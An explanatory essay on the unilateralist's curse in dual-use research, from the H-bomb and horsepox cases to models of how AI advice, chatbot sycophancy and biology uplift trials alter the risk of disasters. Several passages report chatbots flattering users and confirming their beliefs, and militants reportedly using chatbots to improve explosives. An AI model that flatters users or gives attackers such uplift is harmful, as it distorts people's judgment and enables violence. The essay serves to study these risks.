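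Combining the two models gives an estimate of how much such a disclosure adds to the risk of an attack. Suppose five sincere researchers each have the 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly publishing from the earlier example. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 57.8 per cent. If publication raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the overall chance of an attack is about 6.2 per cent. Without publication it would be 1 per cent, so most of the risk comes from the decisions of researchers who would never attack anyone themselves.

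The hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* shows how hard it is to stop publication when many people can publish. In March 1979, federal judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, he accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but feared that a mistaken ruling in its favor could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". *The Progressive* says it conceded that press freedom has limits but argued that the article would not do the immediate, direct and irreparable harm that could justify a ban.

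Others soon made the ban pointless. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Another newspaper printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published its article that November. No terrorist has built a hydrogen bomb since, but this may reflect the difficulty of obtaining the materials more than the wisdom of publishing. In Bostrom's easy-nukes world, publishing would have led to the destruction of cities.

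A dispute over horsepox is closer to Ana's case. In January 2018 a team led by the virologist David Evans, at the University of Alberta, published a paper on how it had made horsepox, which is related to the smallpox virus but doesn't cause disease in people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that two leading journals had rejected the paper before a third accepted it. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the greatest danger lay in the published information, which made it easier to recreate smallpox and escape the strict controls on the remaining samples. He added that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared its own horsepox strain, so the team could have studied a possible vaccine without making the virus from scratch.

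In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) replied that the work might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine and that its methods could help against cancer and malaria. They called the risk "clear, if unquantifiable", but said that capable scientists didn't need their paper as a blueprint and that other people would lack the training and facilities. They had asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper before publication. Their aims were partly commercial, since they mention that making the virus themselves offered commercial freedom.

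Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the horsepox work was a case of the unilateralist's curse. It had the right structure because, as Inglesby observes, a paper needs only one journal to publish it, however many reject it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* makes the same point about researchers, warning that "just one well-meaning scientist" can make dangerous technical information permanently public. But the curse also requires that publication did more harm than good, and the two sides disagree about whether it did.

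They disagree partly about who could use the paper. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox virus*, concluded that the work would remain difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in an erratum to a later article, wrote that the paper might give additional instruction only to people who were already experienced. That is reassuring if experienced people rarely want to kill, as Amodei believes, but less so if AI can supply the missing experience.

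Lewis and colleagues similarly advise publishers to consider which attackers they expect. Publishing an easy result would tell a few highly skilled attackers little, because they could probably rediscover it themselves, but a large number of unskilled attackers might never find it on their own. To judge whether publishing would do more harm than good, a sincere researcher therefore has to estimate what q is before publication and what it would be afterward. Because q is so uncertain, even careful researchers can disagree widely about the value of publishing, and the wider their disagreement, the more likely one of them is to publish something that helps an attacker.

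## What AI assistance changes for each kind of actor

Before posting her method, Ana could ask an AI system whether she should. A good answer might bring her estimate closer to the truth, which would reduce σ, the typical size of an estimation error. The same system might help many more people develop a method to post, which would increase N. If they all asked it for advice, their errors might also stop being independent.

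Some of these changes raise the risk and others lower it. The earlier worked example gives a baseline for comparing them. In that example, five people can each carry out an act worth −1, σ is 1, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 57.8 per cent.

### Sharper judgment and larger groups

If AI advice halved σ, the improvement would be large, about what each person would gain by averaging their own estimate with those of three equally good, independent judges. One person's chance of wrongly acting would fall from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five people wrongly acts would fall to 10.9 per cent.

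The gain disappears if enough other people become able to act. With the smaller σ, a group of 38 is as likely to include someone who goes ahead as the original group of five was, and a group of 500 is almost certain to include one.

The worse the act, the more N must grow to cancel the benefit of a smaller σ, at least if errors follow a normal distribution. When V* is −3, halving σ cuts one person's chance of a mistake from about one in 740 to about one in a billion, so N would have to grow more than a millionfold to cancel the improvement. If errors follow the heavy-tailed t distribution, a roughly sixfold increase in N would be enough.

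Newcomers may also have worse judgment than the people who could already act. Virologists spend years of training hearing about what can go wrong, whereas AI help might supply the skill without that experience. Suppose 1,000 experts can carry out an act worth −3, and their errors in estimating its value have a standard deviation (σ) of 1. The chance that at least one of them mistakenly acts is 74 per cent. For 50 newcomers alone, with a σ of 2, the chance is 97 per cent.

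### When everyone consults the same adviser

Suppose all five people adopt the verdict of one AI system, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. They all act or all hold back, so the risk that anyone acts is 15.9 per cent, the same as for one person deciding alone, and it doesn't rise with the number of people. Posting a dangerous method does most of its damage the first time, so for acts like that one shared adviser is much safer than 500 people judging independently.

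A shared adviser is less attractive when each act adds to the damage. On average, 79 out of 500 people will carry out the act whether their errors are shared or independent. The number will nearly always be close to 79 if the errors are independent, but if they are shared it will usually be zero and occasionally 500. Shared errors are therefore worse if society could cope with 79 such acts but not with 500.

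Most people would probably combine the system's advice with their own opinions. If half the variance in their errors comes from the adviser and half from themselves, the risk is about 41 per cent for five people and 94 per cent for 500. Even if nine tenths of the variance comes from the adviser, the risk for 500 people is about 48 per cent. A shared adviser therefore protects a large group only if nearly everyone follows its advice almost completely.

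An adviser can also be biased toward encouragement. If it adds 0.5 to everyone's estimate and leaves their private errors unchanged, the risk for five people rises to about 84 per cent. If it also halves σ, the risk stays at its original 57.8 per cent, so a moderate bias can cancel the benefit of a large improvement in accuracy.

The table gives the chance of at least one mistaken act when V* is −1.

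| Effect of AI advice | One person | Five people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 15.9% | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| σ halved | 2.3% | 10.9% | over 99.9% |
| Half the variance in errors shared | 15.9% | 41% | 94% |
| Everyone adopts one verdict | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Every estimate raised by 0.5 | 30.9% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| σ halved, every estimate raised by 0.5 | 15.9% | 57.8% | over 99.9% |

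### Flattering chatbots and certainty

Chatbots often lean toward encouragement, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have measured it as agreement with false claims, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for users' political views, and failure to question how users frame a request for advice. Ana might find the last form the hardest to notice. If she asked how to make her paper as useful as possible to vaccine developers, a chatbot could give a helpful reply without questioning whether she should publish it.

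*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments on endorsement, with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people thought they were in the wrong, then read a chatbot's reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the majority. In the other, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

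Participants who received the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right in both experiments. The estimated difference was 2.07 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39) for those who read a reply and 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) for those who had a conversation. The second figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because those participants were discussing something that had really happened to them. But everyone received advice from an AI system, so the experiments show that flattery is worse than candour but not whether it's worse than thinking alone. Quarrels between friends or relatives are also very different from a decision about publishing virus research.

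*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains mathematically how a chatbot can, without saying anything false, mislead someone who reasons well. A person starts with a hypothesis, h\*. Fair evidence, d, would come from p(d | true process), the distribution that reflects how the world works. A sycophantic system instead picks examples from p(d | h\*), the evidence we would expect if the person were right. Someone who mistakes these examples for a fair sample will become more confident in h\* whether or not it is true.

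Suppose Ana is undecided whether publishing would be safe, and any favourable finding is twice as likely to turn up if publishing is safe as if it isn't. If a chatbot shows her five such findings, all of which could be accurate, and she takes them for a fair sample, her confidence that publishing is safe should rise from 50 to 97 per cent.

In the accompanying experiment, people used chatbots while trying to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. Some chatbots had instructions to give examples that confirmed the user's guess, while others were unmodified. The two kinds produced indistinguishable results, which is worrying because nobody had told the unmodified chatbots to flatter users. Another group saw random sequences that obeyed the true rule, many of which contradicted what they expected, so they had to confront evidence that the chatbot users did not see.

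Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases their overconfidence, a result cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026).

An adviser that adds 0.5 to every estimate is only a rough model of this behaviour, because a sycophantic chatbot follows the user and may encourage an opponent of an act as readily as a supporter. If the chatbot doubled every estimate, positive or negative, no estimate would change sign, and the risk in the basic model would stay the same.

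But few people act as soon as their estimate is above zero. If each of the five people acts only when their estimate exceeds 0.5, the risk is 29 per cent. Doubling every estimate raises it to 43 per cent, because anyone whose unaided estimate was above 0.25 now acts. The encouragement is also unlikely to reach supporters and opponents equally, since people mostly ask for help with things they are thinking of doing.

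Sycophancy also weakens the protection that a common adviser might otherwise provide. If 500 people consult the same chatbot and it agrees with each of them, it leaves their individual errors uncorrected.

### How much AI adds to ability

Ben needs to know whether his plan will work and has little use for reassurance that he is in the right. He would therefore prefer a candid and accurate adviser, as Ana should. Such an adviser could make his attempt more likely to succeed.

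Researchers call the increase in what a person can do with AI help "uplift". Uplift raises the number of well-meaning people able to act. It also raises the share of would-be attackers who are able to attack. That share is one of the four probabilities that make up q, the probability that a given person with access carries out an attack. Nobody can ethically run a trial on would-be attackers, so researchers measure uplift by giving volunteers safe tasks that call for similar skills.

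Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

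The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The group also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the trial. None of the models had the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing, with a larger share of the AI group getting through at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful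 resource.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in a later analysis, which suggests that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

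For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives a multiplier of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. In the earlier example, a million people with access and a q of one in a million give a 63 per cent chance of an attack. If AI multiplied q by 1.32, that chance would rise to 73 per cent. Across the full range of multipliers, it would be between 50 and 90 per cent.

This translation is very rough. The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find materials and somewhere to work. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. Real attackers might be more persistent than paid volunteers and could continue for more than eight weeks.

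AI helps novices far more with problems they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology hard problems to solve, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use AI models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 for some of the work, while a comparison condition allowed only the internet. Answers with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

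The models often did even better alone than participants did with their help, so participants were losing some of the benefit by using them badly. With more practice, people could get more uplift from the same models.

This study is weaker than the laboratory trial in some respects. Ten people without a science background answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, switching between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. Only the other 47 participants, who had science backgrounds and could program, were assigned at random. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the novices look better by comparison.

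The difference between the two results makes sense if practical skill is harder to get from a chatbot than knowledge. A novice can copy a correct answer but may not recognise by eye that a dish of cells is unhealthy. On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 removed much of the knowledge barrier for novices and perhaps a little of the practical one.

Both studies are dated, because more capable models have replaced the ones they tested. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and mention that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer of the kinds of errors that held participants back.

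Better answers to biology questions might also improve Ana's judgment, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. She could get all the biology right and still badly misjudge how many people would misuse her method, or how soon vaccine developers would have found it without her.

### What terrorists want from a tool

Ability affects q only for people who want to attack and would use the ability they gain. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of terrorism research, that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but that there is limited evidence it significantly increases what they can do. AI helps terrorists produce propaganda and research targets faster. Glazzard and his colleagues find plenty of scenarios for new methods of attack, but much less evidence of a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a weapon.

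Glazzard and colleagues think this reflects terrorists' preference for technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built its bombs with a Swiss pocket timer designed to remind motorists when their parking was about to expire. Glazzard and colleagues recall that President Obama warned in 2009 of terrorist cyber-attacks launched with "a few key strokes on the computer". They know of no destructive cyber-attack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

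AI could even lower q in some cases. An attacker who plans with a chatbot may leave a record that gives the police warning, and one who trusts a wrong answer may waste months on a plan that can't work.

These are good reasons to doubt that today's terrorist groups are about to change their methods. They are weaker reasons to dismiss Amodei's concern about disturbed individuals who have so far lacked the skill for an ambitious attack. A preference for cheap and easy tools also offers little protection if AI makes difficult methods cheap and easy.

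Some direct testimony counts against the sceptics. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in the Netherlands, cite Cambridge University research based on interviews with militants from the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful and improve their tactics. But Boko Haram is an armed organisation that already knew how to make bombs, so its experience provides little evidence about whether AI could make an incompetent individual capable.

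### Counting AI-assisted violence

The same ICCT article, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), also examines plots in Europe and North America. It reports that "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots since the start of 2025 have involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. It concentrates on operational help and leaves out the much more common use of AI for propaganda.

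Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, gives a larger count in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). By 1 July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant", linked to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. The count includes mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so it isn't directly comparable with ICCT's.

Such numbers depend heavily on definitions. A submission to a UK Parliament committee counted four confirmed attacks in the first half of 2025, but it included cases where AI had played a role in the attacker's radicalisation as well as in planning.

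These counts do not measure how many attacks or deaths AI has caused, though they are easily read that way. Tech Against Terrorism describes the deaths only as "linked" to the cases. By November, a Czech news report on the same figures, Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, said in its headline that AI had helped plan attacks and that more than 70 deaths were "confirmed".

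Working out what AI caused requires knowing what each attacker would have done without it. Some would have attacked anyway, in the same way and with the same result. Others might have given up, chosen an easier target or killed fewer people. AI may also have stopped some people from killing anyone, because their conversations with it led to an arrest or its advice was wrong. The effect of AI on the number of attacks is the number it made possible minus the number it prevented, and neither can be calculated from a list of cases in which somebody used AI.

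A suspect's use of AI can have only a loose connection to the alleged crime. According to the German broadcaster DW, the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities and had asked about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette. Those conversations may be useful evidence of what he was thinking, but neither would have helped anyone light a fire.

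Counts of this kind will also rise as chatbots become more popular, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. Suppose that 60 plots come to light every year. If the share of plotters who use a chatbot for some part of the planning rises from a tenth to a half, the number of AI-assisted plots will rise from six to 30 while the total stays at 60. The number of deaths in AI-assisted attacks will rise too, because it includes every victim of those attacks, however little the AI contributed.

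The counts probably miss cases in which attackers used AI. DW notes that it's often hard to find out exactly how attackers used AI because security agencies don't release the information. An attacker who ran an openly available model on a private computer would leave no record with any AI company. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that selection effects are unavoidable when people try to keep their behaviour secret. The number of cases in which AI was decisive is even less certain, and could be anywhere from none to nearly all of those in which attackers used it.

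Goldstein and Sastry separate three questions about any malicious use of AI: whether a system can do it, how well it does it, and whether people actually use it that way. Uplift trials address the second question and include a comparison group without AI, but their participants aren't attackers. The counts of violence cover real attackers but lack such a group, and no study yet has both.

It would be better to track the total number of attacks than the share involving AI, especially for kinds of attack that amateurs have usually failed to carry out. An increase in that number could have causes other than AI, but it couldn't come merely from attackers adopting the same software as everyone else.

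### Better judgment and greater ability together

An AI system that gives better advice will usually also give better technical help, so judgment and ability are likely to improve together. An example with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Suppose that 1,000 people can carry out an act worth −3. Nearly all are sincere, with normally distributed errors and a σ of 1, and q is one in 10,000. AI might reduce σ to 0.75, increase the number of people able to carry out the act to 10,000, or both.

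| | Someone acts by mistake | Someone attacks | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, σ = 1 | 74% | 9.5% | 77% |
| 1,000 people, σ = 0.75 | 3% | 9.5% | 12% |
| 10,000 people, σ = 1 | over 99.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 people, σ = 0.75 | 27% | 63% | 73% |

Better judgment alone nearly eliminates mistakes but doesn't change the chance of an attack, while greater ability alone raises both risks. Together, they leave the overall risk almost unchanged, but most of it now comes from attackers. The attackers' share is even larger if, as Amodei suspects, the people who gain the ability are more likely to attack than those who already had it.

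The table treats the two risks as separate, which understates the value of good judgment when attackers depend on what sincere people publish. In the earlier example of five researchers deciding whether to publish a dangerous method, the chance of an attack was about 6.2 per cent. If AI halved their σ, the chance that at least one published would fall from 57.8 to 10.9 per cent, and the chance of an attack would fall to about 2 per cent. About half of that remaining risk is the 1 per cent that would exist even if nobody published, which better judgment by the researchers can't reduce.

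## Why correcting an estimate restrains only those who want to do good

Estimate correction means lowering one's estimate of an act's value to allow for being the only person optimistic enough to take it. Suppose Ana is one of four biologists who know how to make the flu virus spread more easily, and the other three have said nothing. At first she thinks posting the method would do good. She can make a better decision, without learning anything new about viruses, by asking what posting would be worth given that nobody else judged it worth doing. If three equally competent people considered the question and decided against posting, she has probably missed something and should lower her estimate.

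Bostrom and colleagues borrow the idea from auctions, where economists call it bid shading. A rational bidder works out what the item would be worth if her estimate turned out to be the highest, and bids no more than that. Neither the bidder nor Ana has to know what the others think. Ana's choice matters only if all three of the other biologists hold back, because otherwise one of them will post the method anyway. She can therefore reason as though they will all hold back.

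Someone who can block a project should correct their estimate of its value upward, by asking what the project is worth given that everyone else wants it to go ahead.

### How large the correction should be

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the right correction for a simple case. They assume that the true values of possible acts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad acts are equally common. Each person's first impression is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Everyone knows all this and acts only if their first impression exceeds the same threshold. The threshold that does the most good on average is zero for a person deciding alone, 0.54 for two people and about 1 for four.

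To see where the figure of 1 comes from, suppose Ana's first impression is exactly +1. The average act has a value of zero, and her impression is only as reliable as that background knowledge, so her best estimate is halfway between the two, at +0.5. If nobody else could post the method, she should go ahead. But if the other three would have posted it on any positive impression, and none of them did, then all three impressions were negative, which lowers the expected value of posting to about −0.4.

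If the others also act only on an impression of at least 1, their inaction is weaker evidence, because it shows only that none of their impressions was that high. For someone whose impression is 1, the expected value of acting is then almost exactly zero, so acting and holding back are equally good. This is why 1 is the best threshold for four people.

When V* is −1, Ana now acts by mistake only if her error is above 2, rather than above 1. Her chance of acting falls from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the four acts falls from 49.9 to 8.8 per cent. But the group also misses more good acts. When V* is +1, all four hold back 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent if they follow their first impressions.

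These thresholds depend on good and bad acts being equally common. If the acts had an average value of −1, even a person deciding alone should act only if their impression of an act's value is at least +1.

In large groups, the correction can work well if errors are normally distributed. With a thousand people, the largest error is nearly always close to its average of 3.2, so an estimate well above that is strong evidence that the act is good. If people act only when their estimates exceed 3.2, the chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 falls from near certainty to about 1.3 per cent, while someone still almost always carries out an act worth +1. People needn't know exactly how many others could act, because doubling a group from 500 to 1,000 raises the average largest error only from about 3.0 to 3.2.

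This result does not hold if errors are heavy-tailed. Under the t distribution described earlier, a threshold of 3.2 leaves the harmful act almost certain. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent would take a threshold of about 47, at which the group would also miss an act worth +1 about 99 per cent of the time. With such errors, an extremely high estimate is mainly evidence that somebody has made an enormous error, and that person is probably also among the least likely to apply a correction.

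Bostrom and colleagues conclude that doing the full calculation may typically be infeasible, because human reasoning is limited and people can seldom express the value of a real act as a number that is easy to compare with another. They seem right about the exact threshold, but Ana can still get the direction right and ask for much stronger reasons than she would if only she could post.

Ana could also talk to the other three. If the four averaged their impressions, they would carry out an act worth −1 only 2.3 per cent of the time, and would miss an act worth +1 equally rarely. Both error rates are lower than with private correction. But Ana may not know who the others are, and explaining the method to them to get their opinions could itself be the dangerous disclosure.

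### When everybody makes the correction

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best shared rule is a Nash equilibrium if people want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. This means that no member can improve the result by switching to another rule while the rest keep to the shared one. Other rules that are good for a group sometimes give individual members a reason to break them.

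The proof starts by supposing that everyone shifts the shared rule slightly in the same direction. Each person contributes an equal share of the resulting change in the expected result. The rule is already the best one they could share, so the shift can't improve the result, and neither can any one person's part of it. Because the expected result depends linearly on any one person's probabilities of acting, a large change by one person can't improve it either.

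The condition that people want the same outcomes excludes Ben, who can get more of what he wants by breaking the rule. Including him would also make silence harder to interpret, since he might be holding back the method because he thinks posting it would do good.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* analyses a simpler game in which n researchers can each write a risky paper. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each researcher forms a favourable or unfavourable impression of it, which is correct with probability a. They all want the right outcome, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad.

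Suppose that everyone writes the paper whenever their impression is favourable. One researcher's choice matters only if the other n − 1 stay silent, which would mean that all their impressions were unfavourable. For someone with a favourable impression, the probability that the paper is good would then be

1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))^(n − 2))

If impressions are 75 per cent accurate, each favourable one triples the odds that the paper is good, and each unfavourable one divides them by three. Suppose the odds start even, and one researcher has a favourable impression while the rest have unfavourable ones. With three researchers, the probability that the paper is good is 25 per cent. With fifteen, the odds are about 1.6 million to one against. A rational researcher therefore wouldn't write the paper, so acting on first impressions is not an equilibrium.

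Universal silence isn't a stable answer here either. If everyone stays silent whatever their impression, silence carries no information, and a researcher with a favourable impression should trust it and write the paper. The equilibrium lies between these extremes, with each researcher acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. Call that probability r. Any one of the others stays silent with probability 1 − ar if the paper is good and 1 − (1 − a)r if it is bad. A researcher with a favourable impression is indifferent between writing and staying silent when

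a(1 − ar)^(n − 1) = (1 − a)(1 − (1 − a)r)^(n − 1)

With 15 researchers and 75 per cent accuracy, r is about 15 per cent. If the paper is harmful, each researcher has a 25 per cent chance of a mistaken favourable impression and so a 3.6 per cent chance of writing it. The chance that at least one of them writes it is about 43 per cent.

Adding more researchers barely changes this figure, because each becomes more cautious. With a thousand researchers, r is only 0.22 per cent. The expected number who write a harmful paper settles at about 0.55, so the chance that somebody writes it approaches 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42 per cent. It would be nearly certain if they followed their first impressions. A good paper goes unwritten about 19 per cent of the time in a very large group.

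The table compares four ways for the 15 researchers to decide.

| Method | Harmful paper written | Good paper not written |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their first impression | 98.7% | almost zero |
| Everyone corrects, as in the equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| One researcher decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Correction prevents more than half of the harmful papers, but the group makes fewer mistakes overall if it leaves the decision to one member. Armstrong acknowledges that people with different roles may do better than people who all follow one rule. A majority vote is far better still because it uses all 15 impressions, although the losing side must comply with a decision it thinks is wrong.

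Correction looks weaker here than in the calculation by Bostrom and colleagues because every favourable impression is equally strong. Researchers can't wait for an unusually convincing one, so they can be more careful only by randomly choosing not to act on some of them. Real judgments vary in strength, but probably not as neatly as a normal distribution implies.

The result also depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly publishing were one and a half times as bad as wrongly staying silent, the chance that someone in a very large group writes a harmful paper would fall from 42 to 29 per cent. If it were three times as bad, nobody would write a paper at all. Starting a pandemic is surely more than three times as bad as delaying a vaccine study, so in this model rational and sincere people with such unreliable impressions would never post Ana's method.

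*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* suggests that Bostrom and colleagues were too generous in saying that rationality lifts the curse, but their remark concerns people who know one another's estimates. It draws on Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions and their current beliefs are common knowledge among them. Bostrom and colleagues regard the shared starting assumptions as unrealistic.

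### Whether people make the correction

Auctions provide some of the evidence. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, found that experienced bidders in laboratory auctions behaved much as theory predicts in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, they bid too aggressively and lost money. According to the economics education site EconPort, these bidders had taken part in at least one earlier experiment of the same type, and even in the large groups they did substantially better than beginners. EconPort adds that the design may have encouraged bold bidding, since nobody could lose more than their starting cash.

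A larger group requires a larger correction, so these bidders may have learned a habit that worked in small auctions without understanding why it worked. That would be a bad sign for AI-assisted science, where the number of people able to act may grow quickly.

Oil companies did better when bidding for American offshore tracts from 1954 to 1970. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) compares their bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. The companies could survey the seabed before bidding but couldn't drill exploratory wells, and they often interpreted the surveys very differently. Where more than six companies were potential bidders, their bids were consistent with a full correction. Where there were six or fewer, Hendricks and colleagues found signs of overbidding, because the companies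 overestimated what the tracts were worth.

The overbidding therefore occurred in the smaller groups, the reverse of the laboratory pattern. Perhaps companies were most careful when they could see many rivals. The industry also seems to have learned to correct for the problem before anyone had explained it in print, since the data end a year before the Atlantic Richfield engineers published their account. But these companies employed experts and bid repeatedly, whereas Ana decides only once.

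Juries are closer to her situation, because a single juror can sometimes settle the outcome. The game of the risky paper comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote decides the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may therefore conclude that the others have seen better evidence, and vote to convict as well. The paper shows that requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

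People in laboratory juries do reason this way to some extent. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found that the theory predicted behaviour fairly well. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier experiments, reports a real effect, but one generally smaller than the theory predicts. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) didn't tell participants how reliable their evidence was, and the participants still voted strategically. This is encouraging, because nobody tells Ana how reliable her impressions are either.

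So people probably correct their estimates, but often by too little, and Thaler's auction results suggest that many beginners barely correct at all. Even a partial correction helps. If the four biologists used a threshold of 0.5 when they should use 1, the chance that one of them carries out an act worth −1 would be 24 per cent, about half the uncorrected risk. But one person who ignores the correction undoes much of the benefit. If three of the four use the right threshold and the fourth follows a first impression, the risk rises from 8.8 to 21.5 per cent.

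### When other people would catch the mistake

The benefits of correcting for the curse do not always outweigh the missed opportunities. In his 2016 response, Armstrong accepts the original paper's argument but points out that institutions often deal with the problem already. He thinks it very unlikely that one city would start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries negotiate at length over such questions, and in doing so they would share their information and their estimates of the benefits.

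Some institutions depend on people not correcting their estimates. A market economy needs entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and most of those ideas do turn out to be worthless. The unilateralist's curse gives each entrepreneur good reason to lower their estimate of success. But that doesn't mean they shouldn't try, because society can absorb the failures and keep the occasional success.

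Armstrong thinks the correction matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His example is leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to detect and control pollution. Nobody else was going to catch a mistake, so the designer should have taken much more care. He applies the same reasoning to large technology companies. If one of them quickly gives a huge number of people a popular but harmful product, regulators are unlikely to be able to take it away, so the company shouldn't rely on its first judgment. A small company has less need to worry, because regulators could more easily act against its product later.

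In 2016 he considered future AI an example of all three. Posting a method for making a virus also seems to qualify, since the harm would be rare and extreme, the technology is new, and no regulator can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A biologist deciding whether to begin research may be in a different position if a safety committee will review it first. How far a well-meaning person should correct their estimate therefore depends on what would happen after a mistake as well as on how many others could make it.

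### Reversing the goal

Ben has the same evidence as Ana and makes errors of the same size, but he wants to do harm, so he acts when his estimate is below zero. If V* is −1 and σ is 1, he acts 84 per cent of the time and Ana acts 16 per cent of the time. If better information halves σ, his chance of acting rises to 98 per cent and hers falls to 2 per cent. Because they share an estimate and have opposite goals, the two probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so better information raises his chance of acting by as much as it lowers hers.

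The 84 per cent is only the chance that Ben thinks the act would do what he wants, and he may still lack the ability or opportunity to carry it out. Raising it to 98 per cent would multiply q, the chance that a person with access attacks, by about 1.16 at most. There is even less room for improvement when an act's harm is obvious, because at V* = −3 Ben already recognises the harm 99.9 per cent of the time. Attackers therefore gain fairly little from better information about *whether* an act is dangerous, but could gain much more from better information about how to carry it out.

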